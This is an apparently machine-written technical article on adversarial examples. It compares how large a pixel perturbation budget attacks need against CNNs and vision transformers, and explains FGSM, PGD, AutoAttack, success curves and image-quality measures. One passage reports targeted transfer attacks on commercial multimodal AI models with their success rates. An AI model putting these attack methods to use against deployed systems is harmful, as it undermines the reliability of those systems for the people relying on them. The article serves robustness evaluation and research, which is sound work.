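# Perturbation budget and attack success in adversarial examples, for convolutional networks and vision transformers

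## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and the two kinds of network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, it is usually a copy of a photograph with small changes to its pixels. The network labels the original correctly, for instance as a panda, but labels the copy as something else. People often cannot tell the two images apart. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that the altered images tend to fool other networks, even ones trained on a different set of pictures.

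The size of the change an attack needs depends on the network. Much of the research compares convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design of the 2010s, with vision transformers (ViTs), which were introduced in 2020. Several studies find that attacks on ViTs need larger changes, but researchers disagree about whether the architecture is the reason.

### The perturbation budget

Without a limit, an attack on an image classifier is trivial, since the attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε): the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. For an original image x and an altered image x′ the rule is

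$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

The quantity on the left is the l-infinity norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values (red, green and blue for each pixel), and all of them may change by the full budget at once. The formal definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) also requires that the model classify the original correctly and that the altered values stay within the valid range, normally 0 to 1. A larger epsilon makes misclassification more likely and the change easier for a person to notice (*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, 2016).

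An ordinary digital image stores each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Some papers write budgets as fractions of 255 and others as decimals; multiplying the decimal by 255 gives the number of grey levels.

| Budget as a decimal | Budget in grey levels |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26/255 |
| 0.003 | 0.77/255 |
| 0.005 | 1.28/255 |
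| 0.01 | 2.55/255 |
| 0.0157 | 4/255 |
| 0.0314 | 8/255 |
| 0.1 | 25.5/255 |

It is easy to forget to convert between fractions and decimals when comparing budgets. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) lists nine attacks with a budget of 8/255 and one with a budget of 0.1, which is more than three times as large. The size of the change that a decimal represents also depends on the scale of the inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used an epsilon of 0.007 in a well-known demonstration. This would be nearly two grey levels on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was one grey level for the network they attacked, which took its inputs on another scale.

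A good part of the evidence on CNNs and ViTs comes from a perturbation budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level (1/255). Saving an adversarial image made at this budget as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the perturbation, because saving rounds pixel values to whole grey levels. These results come from feeding fractional pixel values directly into the network. They are a fair measure of the network's sensitivity, but a poor guide to what an attacker could do with an image file.

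Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such small changes matter. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n even when the budget ε stays fixed, so in an image with 150,000 values, many invisible changes can add up to one large enough to alter the classification. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

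### How attacks search within the budget

Most attacks start from the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step and spends the whole budget on it:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

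Here L is the loss, θ the model's parameters and y the correct label. FGSM takes little computation, but it assumes that the gradient at the original image remains a good guide to the loss out to the edge of the budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* against using FGSM as the only test, since its inventors never meant it as a strong attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attack starts at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, moves each pixel value by a small step α, and clips any value that has strayed further than ε from the original. Then it repeats:

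$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The symbol Π stands for the clipping. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That depends on running PGD properly, though. The attack with the 0.1 budget in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection* takes five steps of 2/255, so from any one random start it can move a pixel value by at most 10/255, while the budget allows changes of up to 25.5/255 either way from the original value.

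Croce and Hein identified two further ways in which PGD can fail and make a model look more robust than it is. A fixed step size may suit one model and not another. And the usual loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient that shrinks towards zero when the model is very confident, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on each image:

- APGD-CE, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
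- APGD-DLR, the same method with a loss that does not fade when the model is confident;
- FAB, which looks for the closest point at which the model's decision changes;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and simply queries the model up to 5,000 times.

An image counts as withstanding AutoAttack only if all four of its attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published defences, 13 lost over 10% of the robust accuracy their papers had reported. Any robust accuracy figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it. The size of the reduction varies a great deal. *SDM* (2026) presents a newer attack whose success rate against one defended model was only 1.37% above PGD's and 0.80% above APGD's.

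All of these except Square Attack are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the target model and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial image on one model, the surrogate, and uses it against another, the target. Transfer attacks usually succeed less often than white-box attacks, but they don't need the target's gradients.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. Comparisons of CNNs and ViTs mostly count untargeted success. AutoAttack uses targeted searches even for this untargeted goal, trying nine wrong labels in turn and accepting whichever works.

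### Success rate and robust accuracy

Studies report the outcome of an attack in two ways. Attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified images that the attack makes the model misclassify. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If A is the model's accuracy on unaltered images (its clean accuracy), R its robust accuracy and S the attack success rate, all on the same images, then

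$$S = \frac{A - R}{A} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = A(1 - S)$$

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compares a CNN, ResNet-50, with a transformer, DeiT-S, under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001. The ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.9% and a robust accuracy of 17.8%. Out of every 1,000 test images, it classified 769 correctly without the attack and 178 of those correctly under attack. The attack therefore succeeded on 591 of the 769, a success rate of 77%. The DeiT-S had a clean accuracy of 76.8% and a robust accuracy of 22.1%, so the success rate was 71%.

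The success rate must exclude images that the model already gets wrong, because they need no attack. Some studies instead report one minus robust accuracy, which penalises less accurate models. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reports clean accuracies from 69.4% to 84.0% for the networks tested. With a budget of zero, this measure would give an attack a success rate of 30.6% on the least accurate network and 16.0% on the most accurate. Shao and colleagues use this measure for their transfer attacks and call it an error rate.

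Carlini and colleagues note that some papers use an even looser definition, counting any change of label as a success whether or not the original label was right. Under this definition, an attack could succeed by correcting the network's mistake.

### How the two kinds of network process an image

A CNN slides small learned filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the picture. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it, with the same weights at every position, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. Later layers filter the results at lower and lower resolution, and each value gradually comes to depend on a larger area of the picture. The usual representative is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), in which each block of layers adds its output to its input.

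A ViT first cuts the image into patches. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), each patch is usually 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The results pass through a stack of layers built around self-attention. Each layer computes, for every pair of patches, a weight for how much one should draw on the other, and updates each patch with a weighted average over all of them. Opposite corners of the image can therefore influence each other from the first layer on. Very little of this design is specific to images, so a ViT has to learn from data most of what a CNN has built in about which pixels are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of about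 1.3 million labelled photographs, were a few points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. ViTs overtook ResNets after training on between 14 million and 300 million images.

DeiT has the same architecture as ViT but a different training recipe. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that heavily altering the training images, and optionally learning from a CNN "teacher", makes it possible to train the model on ImageNet alone. The small version, DeiT-S, is a natural comparison for ResNet-50 because it has 22 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 25 million. The base-size ViT has 86 million.

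Some models combine features of both kinds. The simplest hybrids run a CNN first and pass its output to a transformer in place of raw patches. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer that starts with small patches of 4 by 4 pixels, restricts self-attention to local windows that shift from one layer to the next, and merges patches in stages, so that its resolution falls much as a CNN's does. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a CNN built by adding features of transformers to a ResNet one at a time. These included patches at the input, larger filters and a smoother activation function (the simple nonlinear step between layers), but not attention. ConvNeXt matched or beat the Swin Transformer in accuracy. Before changing the architecture, Liu, Mao and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a transformer-style training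 recipe, which raised its clean accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Differences between an old ResNet and a new transformer may therefore be partly due to how they were trained.

### The disputed gap

Shao and colleagues tested a small ViT and a version of ResNet-50 that both had a clean accuracy of 77.6%. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, the ViT kept a robust accuracy of 48.1% and the ResNet 13.2%. At 0.01, both fell to zero. For models with ordinary training, the gap is therefore limited to a narrow range of very small budgets, and it does not appear in every study. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found white-box success rates of 93.1 to 94.1% for CNNs and 99.5 to 100% for ViTs, with little change between budgets of 2/255 and 32/255. The ViTs did slightly worse there, but budgets that start at 2/255 may be too large to reveal a difference like the one Shao and colleagues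 measured.

CNNs may fail at smaller budgets than ViTs because of their architecture, or because of something else that differed between the models in these tests. Shao and colleagues favour the architectural explanation. They argue that ViTs learn features that depend less on fine, high-frequency detail such as sharp edges, which small perturbations disturb most easily. Bai and colleagues point to training and model size. With both roughly matched, they found a gap of 4 points at a budget of 0.001, where Shao and colleagues had found 35. In their adversarially trained models, the gap closed entirely once the CNN was given the transformer's activation function. The choice of attack is a third possible explanation, since no single attack is the strongest against every model, as Carlini and colleagues stress. Shao and colleagues' figures give this some support. At 0.001, their Swin model had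 a higher robust accuracy than the ResNet under PGD (40.0% against 28.2%) but a lower one under AutoAttack (7.9% against 13.2%).

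## What a larger budget gains and what it costs in image quality

For a given network, each correctly classified image has a minimal perturbation, the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it. This minimum is larger for some images than for others, and an attack can succeed on an image only if the budget is at least that large. Raising the budget makes success possible on more images, but it also allows more damage to every image, including those that needed only a small change.

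### The success curve

Write ε*(x) for the size of the minimal perturbation of image x in the l-infinity norm. Imagine an ideal attack that finds a successful perturbation whenever the budget allows one. Its success rate at a budget of ε is the share of the N correctly classified images whose minimal perturbation is no larger than ε:

$$S(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{x : \epsilon^*(x) \le \epsilon\}$$

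The success curve plots S against ε. It is the cumulative distribution of minimal perturbation sizes, so its height at each ε is the share of images whose minimal perturbation is no larger than ε.

Ten images might have minimal perturbations of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.9 and 6 grey levels. A budget of half a grey level is enough for five of them, a success rate of 50%. Doubling the budget to one grey level adds two images, and doubling it again to two adds another two. Doubling it to four adds none, because the one remaining image has a minimal perturbation of six. The curve has reached saturation, the point beyond which a larger budget adds almost no further successes.

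*SDM* includes a measured curve that runs almost to the top. It plots PGD attacks on a ResNet-34 that had adversarial training, which means it was trained on adversarial examples to resist them. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures.

| Budget | Images misclassified | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.53% | |
| 8/255 | 56.55% | 25.02 points |
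| 12/255 | 78.79% | 22.24 points |
| 16/255 | 92.12% | 13.33 points |
| 20/255 | 97.78% | 5.66 points |
| 24/255 | 99.43% | 1.65 points |

The percentages are of the whole test set, so the first row includes images the network misclassified without any attack. The last column shows roughly how the sizes of minimal perturbations are distributed across images. Judging by the PGD results, about a quarter of the images have a minimal perturbation between 4/255 and 8/255, and fewer than 2% have one between 20/255 and 24/255.

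A real attack misses some adversarial perturbations, so its success curve lies on or below the ideal one. The new attack in *SDM* beat PGD by 2.24 points at 8/255 but by only 0.03 points at 24/255. A large budget makes up for a weak search, and attacks differ mostly on the steep part of the curve.

### Estimating the minimal perturbation

A short calculation gives a fair idea of how small these perturbations are for networks with ordinary training. A classifier produces a score, or logit, for each label and predicts the label with the highest one. The margin is the logit of the correct label minus the highest logit among the wrong labels:

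$$g(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} z_j(x)$$

It is positive while the network is right, and an attack succeeds once it drops below zero. For a small perturbation δ, the margin changes roughly in a straight line:

$$g(x + \delta) \approx g(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}$$

As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the attacker does best to move every pixel value by the full ε, here in the direction that lowers the margin. The sum then equals −ε‖∇g‖₁, where the l1 norm, ‖∇g‖₁, is the sum of the absolute derivatives over all pixel values. Setting the margin to zero gives the first-order estimate:

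$$\epsilon^*(x) \approx \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_1}$$

Suppose a 224 by 224 colour image has a margin of 3 and the derivatives have an average absolute size of 0.0125. The l1 norm is 150,528 × 0.0125, or about 1,882, and the estimate is 3/1,882 ≈ 0.0016, which is 0.41/255. If the average is 0.005, the norm is about 753 and the estimate is 0.0040, or 1.02/255. In the first case, changing a single value from its minimum to its maximum would lower the margin by only 0.0125, so the attacker would need 240 such changes. Changing every value in the image by less than half a grey level would have the same effect.

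The example also shows that the choice of budget can greatly affect a comparison. Suppose two networks have a margin of 3 on every image, but the average derivative is always 0.0125 for the first and 0.005 for the second. At a budget of 0.001, the ideal attack fails on both. At 0.003 it succeeds on every image for the first network and none for the second, and at 0.005 it succeeds on every image for both. The second network always needs a budget 2.5 times as large, but a test at a single budget could show either no difference in success rate or a difference of 100 percentage points.

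A large margin does not by itself make a network hard to attack. Doubling every logit leaves every prediction unchanged and doubles both the margin and its gradient, so the estimated perturbation needed to change a prediction stays the same.

An attack succeeds only if a wrong label becomes more probable than the correct one, so lowering the correct label's probability may not be enough. *SDM* describes two altered copies of one image, both within 8/255 of the original. In the first, the correct label had a probability of 30.25% and the next most likely label 20.24%, so the attack failed. In the second, the correct label had a higher probability, 34.74%, but the attack succeeded because a wrong label had 57.45%. PGD's usual loss depends only on the correct label's probability, so maximizing it favors the first copy.

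The estimate can be too high if it considers only the wrong label with the highest logit, because another label may be easier to reach. A margin of 3 with a gradient norm of 753 gives 1.02/255, while a margin of 4 against some other label with a norm of 1,880 gives 0.54/255. A careful estimate takes the smallest ratio of margin to gradient norm across all wrong labels. Pixels that are already fully black or white can move in only one direction, which slightly raises the budget the attacker needs. Most importantly, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a linear estimate is reasonable over half a grey level but may be poor over the 8 to 24 grey levels that attacks on the adversarially trained ResNet-34 often needed.

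### Curves that fall

The ideal success curve never falls as the budget grows. A budget of 8/255 allows every altered image that 4/255 allows, so an attacker can reuse any perturbation that worked with the smaller budget. Measured curves do sometimes fall, though.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained networks to tell marked ballot bubbles from blank ones. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images, half marked and half blank, with APGD, the PGD variant in AutoAttack. They ran the attack with two losses, the usual cross-entropy and the difference between the two logits. The table gives the share of these images that two CNNs (VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and a vision transformer (CaiT) still classified correctly.

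| Model and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.492 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.453 |
| VGG-16, logit difference | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.495 | 0.023 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 0.168 | 0.304 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| ResNet-20, logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CaiT, logit difference | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.092 | 0 |

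With cross-entropy, VGG-16's measured robustness rose from 0 at a budget of 64/255 to 0.453 at 255/255, so the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 54.7% as the budget quadrupled. VGG-16 was no more robust at 255/255 than at 64/255; the attack failed to find perturbations that were available to it. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker set every pixel to any value, so they could replace a blank bubble with a picture of a marked one.

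Mahmood and colleagues traced the failure to rounding. A network turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For one image, ResNet-20 had a logit of 49.2 for the correct label and −48.6 for the wrong one. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities came out as exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, which are also 1 and 0. That gradient was therefore exactly zero, as was the gradient for every pixel. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 kept a tiny gradient, which is enough for an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. A loss based on the difference between the logits doesn't use softmax, and with that loss neither CNN's robustness rose with the budget.

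Rounding explains why the search can stall but does not fully explain why VGG-16 resisted the attack better at the largest budget. One plausible reason is that APGD scales its first steps to the budget. At 255/255, a single step can turn the image into something close to random black and white, where the network may again be extremely confident and the gradient may vanish.

When Mahmood and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on an easier set of ballots without ambiguous marks, the cross-entropy attack failed on every image at every budget, including 255/255. That flat curve is as impossible as VGG-16's rise. The logit-difference attack, however, succeeded on half the images at 64/255 and on all of them at 255/255.

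Flat stretches need the same care, because they don't always mean that attack success has saturated. CaiT's robustness stayed at about 0.5 between 16/255 and 32/255 because the test images came in two groups. The attack succeeded on every blank bubble by 16/255 but on the marked ones only after the budget passed 32/255. A flat stretch can also reflect the limits of one attack. *SDM* compares attacks under a different kind of budget, the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. As that budget grew from 2.5 to 3.0 on CIFAR-10, the success rate of an attack by Carlini and Wagner stayed at about 94.7%. PGD's rose from 99.87% to 99.99%, so the images that the other attack missed were not especially hard.

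### Early and late saturation

White-box attacks on networks with ordinary training reach their maximum success rate at very small budgets. Shao and colleagues' figures for the ResNet correspond to a success rate of 83% at a budget of 0.001 and 100% at 0.01. In the medical-image study in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, the smallest budget tested, 2/255, left few images still to fool, so larger budgets changed little.

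Other curves climb slowly. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested a targeted transfer attack on three commercial models that take both images and text: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The average success rate over 100 pairs of images was:

| Budget | Success rate | Gain per added grey level |
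|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% | |
| 8/255 | 28.3% | 6.1 points |
| 16/255 | 60.0% | 4.0 points |
| 32/255 | 80.0% | 1.3 points |

The success curve is flattening, but doubling the budget from 16/255 to 32/255 still added 20 points, so the rate has not yet saturated. A longer search at 16/255 would not have matched that gain, since going from 300 steps to 500 raised the rate only from 60.0% to 62.3%.

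There are at least two reasons for the slow climb. A targeted attack has to reach one particular outcome, which can never be closer than the nearest wrong outcome of any kind. And a transfer attack works from the gradient of the wrong model. The first-order estimate gives a sense of how expensive that is. Suppose the surrogate gives the right direction for pixels that make up a share q of the target's gradient norm, and the wrong direction for the rest. The two parts pull against each other, the margin falls by only ε(2q − 1)‖∇g‖₁, and the budget needed becomes

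$$\epsilon \approx \frac{g(x)}{(2q - 1)\,\|\nabla g(x)\|_1}$$

When q is 1, the formula gives the white-box estimate. When q is 0.55, only slightly better than guessing, the attacker needs ten times the budget, so the image that took 0.41/255 takes about 4.1/255. The formula has all the weaknesses of a straight-line estimate, but it shows how transfer could raise the required budget from fractions of a grey level to the values in the table.

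"Success" also means something different here, because these models describe an image in words instead of choosing from a list of labels. Yuan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if another model scored the description of the altered image as more than 0.5 similar to the description of the target image. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs at 16/255, the success rate against GPT-5.4 was 44.5% with a threshold of 0.5 and 75.4% with a threshold of 0.3. Success still rises slowly with the budget, but the rates depend on the threshold, so comparing them directly with misclassification rates would mean little.

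### Measuring the damage to the image

The picture's appearance depends partly on how many pixel values change by the full amount and in what pattern, and neither is specified by the budget. Researchers therefore compare the altered image with the original using separate quality measures, most often PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared pixel changes. For n pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1,

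$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10} \mathrm{MSE}$$

The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means a closer match. If every pixel value moves by the full budget, the mean squared error is ε². No perturbation within the budget can do worse, so each budget has a PSNR floor:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} \ge -20 \log_{10} \epsilon$$

| Budget | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
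|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR floor | 48 dB | 42 dB | 36 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB | 18 dB |

Each doubling of the budget lowers the minimum possible PSNR by 6 dB. Real perturbations usually have a somewhat higher PSNR than this minimum because some pixel values change by less than the full budget. If a quarter of the values change by the full budget and the rest don't change, PSNR is 6 dB above the minimum, the same as if every value had changed by half the budget.

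SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two images window by window. For a window a in the original and the matching window b in the altered image,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² its variance and σ_ab the covariance between the two windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by numbers near zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The score for the image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

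LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how far apart two images are in the internal features of a trained network. Its designers fitted the weights on those features to people's judgements about which of two distorted images looked closer to an original. Identical images score 0, and lower scores mean the images are more similar. Because LPIPS is a neural network, an attacker can also construct images that fool it.

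Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, measured how a budget of 8/255 affects ordinary photographs. Their attack uses the usual kind of perturbation, but to change a model's confidence in its answer about an image without changing the answer. The altered images had an average SSIM of 0.892 and an average LPIPS of 0.067, compared with an LPIPS of 0.074 for cropping two pixels from an image and resizing it, and 0.006 for saving it as a high-quality JPEG.

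By LPIPS, the perturbation was about as large as a trivial edit such as a small crop. It may look worse than that comparison suggests, since a small crop shifts the picture slightly but adds no grain. Some images were also worse than the averages, and the worst had an LPIPS of 0.385. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that the change is visible on close inspection in a minority of images.

### What the extra successes cost

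Comparing a model's success curve with the quality measures shows how much attack success a larger budget adds and how much image quality it removes. On the adversarially trained ResNet-34 in *SDM*, moving from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the share of misclassified images from 57% to 92% and lowered the PSNR floor by 6 dB. Moving from 20/255 to 24/255 raised the share by less than 2 points and lowered the floor by 1.6 dB. For the ResNet that Shao and colleagues tested, the PSNR floor is still 40 dB at a budget of 0.01, and any larger budget would have degraded the images without increasing attack success.

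Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, measured both sides of the trade on the same images. The targets were classifiers that judge whether an image is a real photograph or the work of a particular image generator, and the attack tried to make them name a chosen wrong source. Of 50 images that the classifier judged correctly beforehand, the attack succeeded on 45 at 2/255 and on all 50 at 8/255. Yao ran the attack in four directions, such as from real to AI-generated, and took the median image quality for each over all the images attacked, including a few that needed no attack:

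| Budget | Successes | Median SSIM | Median LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 45 of 50 | 0.978 to 0.985 | 0.005 to 0.008 |
| 8/255 | 50 of 50 | 0.801 to 0.853 | 0.077 to 0.137 |

At 2/255, the damage was about the same as that from the high-quality JPEG in the study by Khanmohammadi and colleagues. The 45 successful images had a median PSNR of 43.8 dB, not far above the floor of 42 dB. The larger budget produced five more successes but raised LPIPS roughly tenfold or more across all the images. An attacker who can choose a budget for each image could use 2/255 wherever it works and limit that increase to the five images that need the larger budget. The sample is small, and neither study had people judge the images, so the visible damage can only be inferred from these measures.

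The two studies also report different image quality at 8/255. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found an average SSIM of 0.892, while Yao's medians were all below 0.86. The studies used different images, models and attacks, any of which could explain the difference.

The same perturbation can lower SSIM much more in one image than in another. Suppose a perturbation moves every pixel by 8/255, up or down at random. In a patch of clear sky where brightness varies by about 0.01 around its average, the noise is stronger than the original variation, and SSIM is about 0.53. In a patch of leaves where brightness varies by about 0.2, SSIM is about 0.99. PSNR is 30 dB in both. Plain backgrounds may partly explain why Mahmood and colleagues could see the perturbations on their ballot images from 16/255 upwards.

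Image quality also depends on the pattern of the changes. Brightening a whole image evenly by eight grey levels also gives a PSNR of 30 dB, but it leaves every edge and texture in place, so SSIM stays close to 1.

The third factor is how much of the budget the attack uses. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared seven transfer attacks at 16/255, where the PSNR floor is 24 dB, in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*. Average PSNR ranged from 25.6 to 28.6 dB, equivalent to a typical change of about 13 grey levels per value for the attack that damaged the image most and 9 for the one that damaged it least. They point out that gradient-based attacks tend to push a large share of pixel values to the limit, which produces coloured speckle and rings around edges.

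Dai and colleagues tested whether this could be avoided by adding a penalty on the largest pixel change to MI-FGSM, an attack that takes repeated steps and carries over part of the direction from earlier ones. The budget was the same, and the largest change still reached 16/255 in most cases, but the images were measurably cleaner. Average PSNR rose from 26.9 to 29.5 dB and LPIPS fell from 0.289 to 0.198, while the success rate rose slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. They suggest, as a plausible explanation, that fewer values sit at the limit.

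The ranking of two attacks by image quality can depend on the measure used. GRA, another of the seven attacks, did worse than MI-FGSM on PSNR (26.6 against 26.9 dB) and on a multi-scale version of SSIM (0.902 against 0.923), but better on LPIPS (0.262 against 0.289).

Comparing image quality at the same budget can also mislead, because the attack that leaves the cleanest image may simply be the least successful one. Plain PGD had the highest PSNR of the seven attacks, 28.6 dB, but an average success rate of only 32%. MDCSMEF, which averages gradients over points near the current image, succeeded 81% of the time at 28.1 dB. Dai and colleagues argue for comparing image quality at equal success rates instead. They ran each attack at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and found that the stronger attacks matched PGD's 32% at much smaller budgets, with better scores on the quality measures they reported.

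To reach a success rate of about 50%, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255 and MDCSMEF needed 6/255. The corresponding PSNR floors are about 21 and 33 dB. These success rates overstate pure transfer because they are averages over seven target networks and the surrogate itself. If PGD fooled the surrogate every time, for example, its 32% average would correspond to about 22% on the other seven networks. MI-FGSM and MDCSMEF used the same surrogate, images and targets, so the nearly fourfold difference in their budgets comes entirely from the choice of attack. That difference is larger than the 2.5-fold difference between the two imaginary networks above.

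## The view that transformers need larger budgets because of the features they learn

The claim that ViTs withstand larger budgets than CNNs comes largely from Shao and colleagues, who published their comparison in 2021 and revised it in 2022. The evidence for this gap is much stronger than the evidence that the features ViTs learn cause it.

### The AutoAttack comparison

Shao and colleagues attacked publicly available ImageNet networks, using 1,000 test images for each and budgets from 0.001 to 0.01. They chose public networks because the designers had tuned each one's training separately, whereas a single shared training recipe might suit some designs better than others.

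The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for some of these networks. ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 are small, base and large ViTs with 16-pixel patches. ResNet50-32x4d is a variant of ResNet-50, and SEResNet50 is a ResNet that learns how much weight to give each of its internal channels. The last column gives the estimated budget at which the attack success rate reaches 50%.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | Half-success budget |
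|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.0014 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.0011 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 46.6% | 8.5% | 1.0% | 0.0014 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 77.7% | 30.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0008 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0006 |
| SEResNet50 | 75.7% | 21.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0007 |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 16.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0007 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0006 |

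At a perturbation budget of 0.01, all eight networks had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. At 0.001, the gap between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d was 35 points. This is too large to be due to sampling error, which with 1,000 images could change a robust accuracy by about 3 points.

The three ViTs had trained on 14 million images before ImageNet, and the four CNNs in the table had not. To address this difference, Shao and colleagues also tested two CNNs that had trained on 100 million and 940 million extra images. Their robust accuracy at 0.001 was 6.5% and 8.1%, lower than that of ResNet50-32x4d. This is decent evidence that extra images don't make CNNs robust, but it doesn't show what they do for ViTs. DeiT-S/16, which trained on ImageNet alone, falls between the ViTs and the CNNs. The larger DeiT-B/16 had a robust accuracy of 20.4%, slightly below SEResNet50, so not every transformer ranked above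 every CNN. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that early claims of ViT robustness often came from unfair comparisons between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller CNNs.

### The budget for half success

A test at a single budget can be misleading, so it helps to compare the budgets at which attacks reach the same success rate on different networks. ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d are easy to compare this way because both have a clean accuracy of 77.6%. For either network, the attack success rate is 50% when robust accuracy falls to 38.8%, half the clean accuracy.

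For the ViT, this happens somewhere between 0.001 and 0.003. Drawing a straight line between the two measurements gives

$$\epsilon_{50} = 0.001 + 0.002 \times \frac{48.1 - 38.8}{48.1 - 6.0} \approx 0.0014$$

For the ResNet, it happens between zero and 0.001:

$$\epsilon_{50} = 0.001 \times \frac{77.6 - 38.8}{77.6 - 13.2} \approx 0.0006$$

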